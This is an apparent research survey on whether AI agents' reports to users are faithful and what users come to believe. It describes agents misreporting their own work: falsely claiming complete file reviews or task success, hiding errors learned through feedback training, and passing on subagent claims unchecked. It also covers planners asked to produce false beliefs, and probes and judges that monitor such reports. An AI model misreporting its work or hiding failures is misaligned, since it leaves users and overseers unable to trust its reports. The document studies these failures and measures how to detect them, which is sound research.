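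In A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both for cooking. Afterwards, the self-interested robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest for itself. The robot that assumes she sees everything uses the right-hand cupboard, which would be quickest for someone who could see where things were. The considerate robot spends four points to put each item back where she expects it.

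In D, a robot taking the shortest path goes over the warning sign and knocks it down, so the human walks on the wet floor and slips. The considerate robot takes a detour and loses two points. In E, the human can see food through an open cupboard door but can't see that it has expired. She eats it and gets sick, losing three points for the time and five for the illness. The considerate robot takes one more step to close the door.

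The third robot shows why concern for people's welfare isn't enough. It gives the human's prospects as much weight as the considerate robot does, but it lets her slip and get sick because it ignores the difference between what she sees and what is true. In A and C it does no damage only because the dishes belong in the cupboard it happens to choose.

The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and used them to compute the human's prospects. In experiments A and B, the robot knew that the human wanted either the dishes or the utensils, considered these equally likely, and knew how she would search for each. The results show that the reward works when someone has already described how the person behaves, but not that a robot could learn this about a real person. Klassen and colleagues suggest inferring it from people's behaviour, which they list as an unsolved problem. Experiment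 C is a small exception, because the human was less persistent than the robot expected. Putting things back still worked because it helps anyone who looks in the usual place first.

The method also never represents the human's beliefs, such as her belief that the floor is dry. Her beliefs affect the result only through the policies that the researchers wrote for her. The reward therefore can't penalise a false belief that does her no harm, and a task whose purpose is to find something out is difficult to describe.

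If Ana wrongly believes the report is safe but never needs it again, this reward gives the assistant no reason to correct her. A penalty of zero is evidence that she came to no harm, but not that she knows what happened. In E, the robot avoids harm by keeping food out of sight, so it's even possible to score well while leaving someone less informed.

### Planning for what people will believe

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith represent beliefs explicitly in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*. Their program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a required goal and preferably also leaves people with particular beliefs. For example, the goal may be to change a bank password, preferably without other people learning the new one.

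The program can partly address unstated effects by generating these preferences automatically. Given a list of facts and a list of people, it can add a preference that each person have a correct belief about each fact. Ten facts and four people give forty beliefs to get right. Beliefs about another person's beliefs, such as what Ana thinks Ben believes, would add 120 more. But these preferences don't cover a fact that nobody thought to list, such as the copy on Ana's laptop.

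In one test, eight agents each had a secret and could move around and make announcements. Given only the required goal, the program found a plan with four actions. When it was also given a preference for true beliefs, it found a plan with nineteen actions, which gave the agents 63 of the 64 true beliefs they could have had.

The same program can also plan to mislead. When the researchers told it to prefer false beliefs in another version of the test, its plan produced 52 of a possible 64. Representing beliefs explicitly makes it possible to request a plan that leaves the user informed, but someone still has to choose that preference.

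These scores are calculated from the planner's point of view. A preference for true belief about f counts as satisfied if the planner believes f and believes that the other agent believes f. Here the researchers specified which announcements the agents would accept, so the planner was certain how they would respond. An assistant that scored itself this way would give itself full marks for informing Ana whenever it believed she had taken in its message, even if she had not.

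### Learning from people who see only part of the work

We could try to learn from Ana's reactions. Many AI developers already train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training favours the ones they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of what the system did.

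In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If she sees no error, she can't tell whether the installation failed. If she tends to assume that it worked when she sees no error, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

The mathematics starts with a table B of the person's beliefs. For each thing she may observe, o, it gives the probability that she assigns to each possible course of events. If G is the value of each course of events to her, then B·G gives the average value that she expects after each observation. The probability that she prefers o to o′ is

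σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The larger the difference in expected value, the more reliably she chooses the better option, and β measures how reliable she is.

Suppose Ana sees either "backup complete" or "backup failed". When she sees "complete", she thinks there is a 90% chance that the backup worked and a 10% chance that the assistant hid an error. A hidden failure is worse for her than a visible one, because she won't know to make another copy.

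| What happened | Its value to Ana | What she sees | The value she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup worked | 10 | "Backup complete" | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 |
| The backup failed and the assistant hid the error | −10 | "Backup complete" | 8 |
| The backup failed and the assistant showed the error | 0 | "Backup failed" | 0 |

Ordinary training treats the user's choices as if she had seen everything, so it assigns a value of 8 to a hidden failure and 0 to a visible one. An assistant whose backup has failed therefore does better by hiding the error. The assistant also has no reason to prefer a working backup to a hidden failure.

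Lang and colleagues prove that when what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, an assistant that is optimal by her feedback but not by her real interests will appear to perform better than it does, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. They call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. In the backup example, Ana expects only 8 from a backup that is really worth 10, so the assistant might waste time on unnecessary tests to reassure her.

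### What her choices reveal if we know how she forms beliefs

A designer who knows the table B no longer has to treat Ana's choices in training as if she had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the designer can use her choices to infer the differences between the values she expects, then work backwards to G. An unknown constant added to all the values doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

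But B·G may not determine G. Suppose a hidden failure and a working backup are each worth 8 to Ana. The average after "backup complete" is again 8, so she makes the same choices as before. Even a designer who knows that she assigns 90% to a working backup may be unable to tell whether she minds hidden failures. Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the set of differences that feedback leaves undetermined, and show that it can be large enough for a system to do arbitrarily badly while fitting all the feedback.

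More varied observations can remove this ambiguity. Suppose Ana sometimes sees "backup complete in one second", which makes her think that a working backup and a hidden failure are equally likely. She then expects 0 under the original values of 10 and −10, but 8 under the alternative values of 8 and 8. Her choices therefore distinguish the two sets of values, and together the messages determine all the values up to a constant.

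In proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues found that modelling what the person can't see can improve the result. Obtaining B is harder. They cite Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), who found that one can't learn both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. For instance, if Ana never suspects hidden errors and values a working backup at 8, she again makes the same choices between "complete" and "failed" as the wary Ana in the table.

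A checker can't reliably infer what a user knows from her approval. Ana might give a thumbs-up whether she is fully confident that the backup worked or suspects that it didn't. Lang and colleagues also left out the effect of an AI system telling people about the outcomes of its actions, mentioning it only as a further problem. Ana relies on such statements when the assistant reports what it did.

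### Beliefs as features

Ana can't realistically assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes her beliefs by *features*, which are general properties such as "a backup exists". For each observation, the model gives a number for how strongly she believes each feature is present. Her feedback is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by how much she values the feature.

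In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp on video. If a designer knows that these evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval becomes useful evidence that they value grasping, and the designer can then reward real grasps.

The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the person believes in across all observations. Suppose the features are "a backup exists" and "it can be restored", and Ana believes that both are present when she sees "complete" and neither when she sees "failed". Her feedback then reveals only the total value of the two features, not how she would value a backup that exists but can't be restored. If she also sees "complete,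 but the restore test failed", and believes it, her feedback reveals the value of each feature.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a list of the features Ana uses, so they allow a substitute model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that her true belief model can. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, a designer can use it to infer what she wants. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the features people use. The work is theoretical, and they call this proposal preliminary.

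The substitute is less useful for checking the claim "she knows the report is lost". It can recover what Ana values without identifying which of its features she uses to think, so even a successful substitute may not show whether she believes the report is lost.

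## Comparing agents' reports with logs of what they did

A checker can find out whether the assistant sent Ana a message without knowing anything about her beliefs. Software agents leave a record of their tool calls, and the files, databases and mailboxes they worked on show the results. A checker can answer most questions about what an agent did by comparing its report with these records, and researchers have now made this comparison for thousands of reports.

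### One report, claim by claim

The checker splits the report into claims that could each be true or false independently. For each claim, the checker looks for relevant tool calls, file changes or facts about the end state, then labels the claim supported, contradicted or uncheckable.

Suppose the assistant reports: "The backup failed because the disk was full. I searched the whole archive, and it has no other copy of the report. I didn't change any settings. I told Ana that the backup failed, so she knows the report is lost." Its log has five entries:

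1. Run the backup. It stops with an error code and gives no cause.
2. List the archive's "2026" folder. It holds twelve files, none of them the report.
3. Raise the retry limit in the backup settings from 1 to 3.
4. Run the backup again. It stops with the same error code.
5. Send Ana the message "The backup failed." The mail server accepts it.

| Claim | Relevant evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The backup failed | Entries 1 and 4 | Supported |
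| It failed because the disk was full | Neither run gave a cause, and the assistant never checked the disk | Uncheckable |
| I searched the whole archive | Entry 2 covers one folder, and there is no other search | Contradicted |
| The archive has no other copy | None for the other folders | Uncheckable from the log |
| I didn't change any settings | Entry 3 | Contradicted |
| I told Ana that the backup failed | Entry 5 | Supported, if "told" means "sent a message" |
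| She knows the report is lost | None | Uncheckable |

A checker can settle the claim about the archive's contents by looking in the other folders. The cause of the failure may stay unknown, but the log shows that the assistant had no basis for naming one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they establish, even though a claim of the second kind may still be true. They leave a claim unresolved if the records needed to judge it are missing.

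*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* counts an agent's claim *not* to have done something as supported if no logged action touches the thing the claim names. A false denial can therefore look supported if the log is incomplete.

The evidence must also concern the same object and time as the agent's report. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent off a fix for a web service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but for the previous version, and the new one had not started. In another, an agent reported that its fix was already part of a set of proposed changes, but the project had accepted that set over an hour before the fix existed.

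Claims about outcomes need evidence that somebody checked the outcome. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. The tests might well have passed, but the agent could not know that without running them.

Checkers have to judge how much to infer from a tool's normal behaviour. One agent ran a standard installation command and reported that it had generated a particular file. The command had succeeded and normally generates that file, but the agent never looked for it. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, while their automatic detector flagged it. The same judgement is needed for the assistant's message to Ana, since mail servers usually deliver the mail they accept.

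### Did the agent open the files?

Smyth and colleagues designed their test, OverclaimBench, around the easily checked claim "I reviewed all the files." The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

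A program first lists the lines in each file that appear in no other file of the task. The file counts as touched if even one of these lines appears in the output of a tool call, which is generous to the agent. Files read by subagents, the helper agents that some agents start, also count.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files. It classifies the agent as having claimed a complete review, admitted that it left files unread, or not mentioned them. This step depends on the model's judgement, unlike the mechanical check for unread files.

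The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times on each of five tasks, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them. The table covers only the reviews in which the agent left at least one file untouched.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
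| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
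| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but mostly because it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Users of Claude Opus 5 were more likely to learn this, even though that model made false claims six times as often.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files to see whether the unread material mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

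In a further 1,200 runs with Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents increased the proportion of reviews that touched every file. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the agent misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher than without subagents.

These rates come from demanding tasks that used large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. But the rates also miss some overclaiming, because the definition of "touched" is generous. In 18% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines, and the test could not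 count a claim of full reading as overclaiming.

### Did the task succeed?

A checker who can inspect the end state doesn't have to follow every step. Advani used tau2-bench, a public collection of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the one the task requires. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. In 616 of these failures, or 36%, the agent claimed success in its closing message, for instance by telling the customer a refund had gone through, which Advani calls false success. In another 44%, the agent admitted failure, asked for confirmation or handed the customer over to a person. The remaining messages were unclear.

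Word patterns in the agent's closing message determined these labels, so an agent that issued the refund it announced but got another part of the task wrong could count as a false success. Manual labels for 200 failures matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases, which suggests that such mistakes are a minority.

The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

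The rate was also nearly half in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. If that explains the difference, letting Ana check for herself might help more than any check on the assistant's wording. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only the telecom tasks had this feature and they produced just 15 false successes.

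In a second collection, AppWorld, agents recorded "success" in 76% of the failed runs analyzed. That figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and excludes agents that stopped without recording a status, as well as agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished.

Outside a benchmark, developers usually have no reference database, so they often ask a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested whether five such judges gave false successes higher suspicion scores than real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one false and one real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success, but false successes contain that language.

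A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it scored below 0.7 when moved between the airline and shop settings. It had learned how agents in one setting tend to write when they fail, so an agent that wrote differently could evade it.

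### Reports from real work

Unlike benchmarks, which fix the tasks in advance, field studies use whatever work people happened to record. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, counting a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. A language model extracted 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them (about 3,640) the agent had misreported its own work. Even if each of these came from a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one.

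These episodes rose as a share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems fell. Agents did not necessarily make more false reports, because the share would also rise if faulty code became rarer faster than false reports did. Part of the rise may also come from command-line sessions becoming a larger proportion of the total, since misreporting makes up a larger share of problems there than in code-editor sessions. The trend within each setting is still upward but not statistically significant.

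Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied complaints rather than sessions. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. Of these, 679 (10.3%) were about agents misrepresenting what they had done.

They also showed 73 experienced users examples of failures and asked which they had encountered. How often participants had encountered a type of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants rated misrepresented actions as serious and hard to notice, so users probably never post about the false reports they don't notice.

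*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared plans, reports and logs in 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report had four claims, so reports had to leave out most of the work. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even when it just had to name the types of action, such as reading or writing.

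The same study shows how the matching step can go wrong. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the claim as supported or unsupported by the log. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model labeled 67% supported, while a human coder who hadn't seen its labels judged only 36% supported. The study therefore draws no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported.

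In Yang and colleagues' study, one researcher checked 435 sampled reports against the logs by hand, and a second verified the labels. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

They separately studied 339 such claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often made real progress. For example, one agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a problem like this.

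They then built FaithDetector using GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log up to that point, and checks each claim for the kinds of error they had found. On 2,356 claims with clear labels, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

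Both results look much better than those of Advani's judges, which were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks also differ, and checking one claim against a log may be easier than deciding whether a whole job succeeded. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may contain the same errors as the detector's output.

### What each percentage measures

| Source | Figure | Share of what | Effect of selection |
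|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% misleading | Reviews that left a file untouched | Demanding tasks that readily produce gaps; silence counts as well as false claims |
| Advani | 36% false success | Failed customer-service tasks | Leaves out false claims about tasks that succeeded |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% misreporting | Problems to which a developer objected | Misses false reports that nobody noticed or mentioned |
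| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% misrepresented actions | Failures described on Reddit | Favours failures that are annoying enough to post about |
| *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* | 9.4% mentioned | Logged actions | Falls as sessions get longer; not an error rate |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim | Sampled reports | Misses claims that the researchers couldn't resolve or didn't extract |

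Ranking these figures would not show which agents are more honest. Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs, and an agent could lower the 6% just by failing less often. Yang and colleagues' figure comes closest to what someone needs when deciding whether to trust a report they have just received. But it counts reports rather than claims, so a long report has more chances to fail than a short one.

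The three studies of logged coding sessions are not independent either. All three use SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to make public, although it supplied only 5,785 of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues also took their challenged claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. If people who publish their sessions use agents unusually carefully, or choose unusually suitable tasks, all three studies share that bias.

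### The developers' own measurements

AI developers also measure this behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports scores for "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. These results are hard to compare because the first is a score on chosen tests and the second is a category of behaviour in real use, so their denominators differ, as they do in the studies above.

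Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. If a subagent replies "I searched the whole archive", the reply appears in the main agent's log as the result of a tool call. A checker who accepts that reply as evidence will label the main agent's claim supported, even if the subagent opened only one folder. To catch this, the checker has to read the subagent's log too.

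OpenAI has traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Lang and colleagues predict the same kind of result in their analysis of hidden error messages. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that learning to admit "this can't be done" may not carry over to admitting "I could have done this but didn't". The training may still have helped, but nobody ran o3 on the same reviews for comparison.

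### True reports that mislead

Suppose the assistant deletes an old folder to free space, and the folder held the only other copy of Ana's report. It then writes, "The backup failed, and I have told Ana." Both claims are true and the log supports them, but nobody who reads the message will learn how the report was lost.

A checker can't require an agent to mention everything it did, because the report would be as long as the log, so someone has to decide which omissions matter. In OverclaimBench this follows from the task, because the user asked for a review of every file. Ana's request to "sort out the backup" doesn't specify what to cover, so the checker has to judge what she would have wanted to know.

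Scoring only false claims could make agents' reports worse, because an agent can avoid false claims by reporting less. Yang and colleagues propose testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one so cautious that it withdraws claims of real achievements. A good method should give the accurate report the highest score. They haven't yet tested whether training on such scores would improve agents' reports.

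*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that when agents kept to their stated plans, their reports resembled the log, but the further they departed from a plan, the more their selective reports resembled the plan instead. A user who had approved the plan could easily conclude that the agent had followed it. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of six types of action and most reports contain few claims. It also gives no reason to assume that agents intend to mislead. Whether an agent knows that its report is misleading is a question for research on its internal activations.

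The log shows even less about the reader. Entry 5 in the worked example shows that a mail server accepted a three-word message to Ana. A read receipt would also show that someone opened it, but only a reply would begin to show how Ana understood it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, and the user asked how that could have happened. The user had plainly read the number, and was right to doubt it because there were only ten tasks. If Ana doesn't reply, the log will look the same whether she understood the message, misread it or never opened it.

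## Evidence from inside the language model

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to restore her report from the backup. The restore fails, but the assistant writes, "Your report is back in its folder." The log shows that this is false, but not whether the assistant's language model represented the task as unfinished when it wrote the sentence. The fault is in the reporting if it did, but otherwise the assistant needs better ways to check its work. A log also can't show whether the model represents Ana as knowing something when the assistant writes "she knows".

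Asking the assistant afterwards what it did isn't conclusive, because it answers by generating new text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises an experiment in which researchers asked a model, at different points in a conversation, which secret value it had picked. The answers changed, and the researchers concluded that the model's belief was changing. But the added conversation may have led to a different answer even if the model had no earlier belief about the value.

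Researchers can instead examine the model's *activations*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. A probe learns to predict a label from one of these lists, x. A typical probe computes σ(w·x + b), where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

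### A probe for false completion reports

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect when agents report unfinished tasks as done. They call it *completion unfaithfulness* when the recorded steps of a run don't show that the agent completed the task as required, but its final message claims or strongly implies that it did. An agent that fails and says so is faithful, and so is one that uses a web page in place of a missing file and discloses this. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

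The researchers gave nine types of task to agents built on three open models. Five types were impossible: the file reader was broken, the file didn't contain the answer, a decoy file sat beside a useless one, the download failed, or the document didn't exist. The other four were similar tasks that the agents could complete. The agents attempted every task under three prompts: one with an instruction not to give up, one with an instruction to admit limitations, and one with neither.

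This produced 3,210 usable runs. Agents completed the task in 1,431, honestly reported failure in 839 and falsely reported success in 940. People labelled the final messages for the impossible tasks. They didn't have to study the agents' steps, because the set-up already ruled out success.

At each step, the model receives the task and the history so far, then writes its next move. The probe reads the activations at the last token of that input, before the model writes that move. It combines readings from the first step, the last few steps and the current one, all from a single layer. It caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, depending on the model, and 73% to 78% of the reports it flagged were false.

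The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every false report ranks above every faithful one. The last column, calculated from the make-up of the dataset, is for a hypothetical detector that recognises impossible tasks but only guesses which of them will end in a false report.

| Agent's model | Probe | Best language-model judge | Recognising impossible tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
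| Qwen3-14B | 0.923 | 0.844 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.934 | 0.838 | 0.80 |

The judges barely beat the imaginary detector, but they were older models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The probe did clearly better. If the test runs had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset, the probe must have ranked false reports above honest failures in at least 74% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model. It therefore detects more than task difficulty.

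Even so, the result doesn't show that the model represents the task as unfinished. Xu and colleagues trained the probe to predict false reports, and anything that tends to precede such reports could improve its predictions. Leaving out the first step, when the agent has not yet used any tool, lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, so some of the signal comes from the task itself.

A more direct test would be to train a probe on honest runs to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, then apply it to runs with false reports. If the probe classified those tasks as unfinished just before the agent reported success, that would be much better evidence that the model had represented the failure internally.

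### Correcting the agent while it works

When the probe's risk estimate exceeds 0.5, MCAIR interrupts the agent with a written instruction to check its evidence and disclose any failure or substitution. It does the same before the agent's final message reaches the user. The table shows the share of impossible tasks that ended in a false report.

| Agent's model | Prompt | Without correction | With correction |
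|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Admit limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Admit limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average fall is 40.6 percentage points. Every task was impossible, so an agent that always admitted failure would have scored perfectly, and the experiment can't show whether these interruptions also make agents withdraw true reports of success. The agents compared with MCAIR also received no instruction to check their evidence, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that instruction and how much from the probe.

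Individual runs show other problems. One agent couldn't download the document it was supposed to analyse, so it used another with a similar title. The estimated risk stayed high through two revisions of the agent's final message, which still reported success. Another agent eventually admitted that it had saved no summary, but the probe's risk estimate was still 0.77. A third had to find an ingredient in a presentation that didn't contain it. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe's risk estimate was 0.0004.

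The probe worked well on unfamiliar prompts. When Xu and colleagues left one of the three prompts out of training, the AUROC stayed close to 0.9 or above in nearly all cases. The probe was less reliable on new types of task. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained without PDF tasks scored 0.902 on them, but one trained without web-search tasks scored 0.498 on them, no better than guessing. Adding four labelled examples per prompt and type of outcome raised the web-search score to 0.842.

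Each model needs its own probe, and running it requires access to the model's activations. Companies that sell models only as an online service may not provide that access. Xu and colleagues also didn't test agents trained to evade the probe.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of what a character in a story believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor believed it.

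The researchers tested the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true, but they predicted Noor's belief well only on a small group of heads in the middle layers, where accuracy was over 80%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probes for a model that also processes video.

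A probe finds an association between activations and a label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that this association doesn't establish what would happen if someone changed the activations. The information might be present without affecting the model's answers. To test whether it does affect them, Zhu and colleagues *steered* the model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, and asked it what the characters believed.

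| Direction of the push | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when she didn't | Correct in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "She believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "She believes this, and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering along the direction the probes had found for the character's belief had almost no effect, but steering along the direction that combined her belief with the facts doubled accuracy when she hadn't seen the change. In DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised that accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering may have made this model favour the false-belief answer whether or not the character had seen the change.

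Steering can also push activations to values that never occur naturally. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines a feature that helps distinguish people and things a model has information about from those it doesn't. Setting the feature far above its natural range clearly changed how often the model declined to answer for lack of information, but setting it near the top of that range did not. An edit can therefore change behaviour even if the model doesn't rely on the feature's natural values.

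*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes two other interventions that don't require choosing a direction and a strength. *Ablation* replaces an activation with zero or an average to see whether the behaviour depends on it. *Patching* replaces it with the activation the same model computed for another text, which makes an unnatural value less likely. *Mechanist* (2026) used ablation to confirm the roles of separate attention heads for personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others in the Pythia family of models.

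### How a model tracks what characters know

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to work out how a model answers questions about what characters believe. In a story like theirs, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and fills hers with tea, so the answer is "tea".

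The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on both stories and copied activations at the last token from the second run into the first. Copying from a layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea", while copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the right answer in either story.

This suggests that the earlier layers hold a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself. In the second story the pointer means "the first drink", and in the first story the first drink is beer. The model appears to work as follows:

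1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. It stores the marks for the character and the container with the drink that belongs to them.
3. When a question names a character and a container, it uses their marks to find the position of the right drink.
4. It uses that position to retrieve the drink's name.

Prakash and colleagues call this retrieval of stored information a *lookback*. The model uses another lookback for information about who can see whom. If no character can see another, the model answers "unknown" when asked what Bob believes about Carla's container. When the researchers patched in activations from a story stating that Bob could see Carla, the model named the drink instead.

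The work is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict the surprising answer "beer". But they analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, and those stories included an explicit statement whenever one character could see another's actions. The assistant's log contains no such statement about whether Ana read her email.

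The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes of wording can also alter how a model represents someone else's beliefs, even when the changes shouldn't matter, whereas representations of the facts are fairly stable. It also reports that models that correctly predict someone's beliefs don't always act on the prediction. An assistant might therefore represent Ana as uninformed and still write "she knows".

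### The model's picture of its user

Ana is a participant in a conversation rather than a character in a story. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on artificial conversations held out from training.

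Changing these representations changed the model's advice. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to "low", it claimed there were no direct flights. The probes that were best at reading an attribute were not the best at changing it, so Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each task.

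Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, combined reading a model's activations with changing them. They gave a model conversations, many of them real, and asked it multiple-choice questions about each user. They then trained a system to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, had to reproduce the answers from those numbers.

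Changing the numbers switched 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about a chosen attribute to the intended value. Changes of the same size based directly on the original activations switched 21%, and random changes switched 13%. On average, the method also altered 37% of the answers about other attributes, so it was only partly selective.

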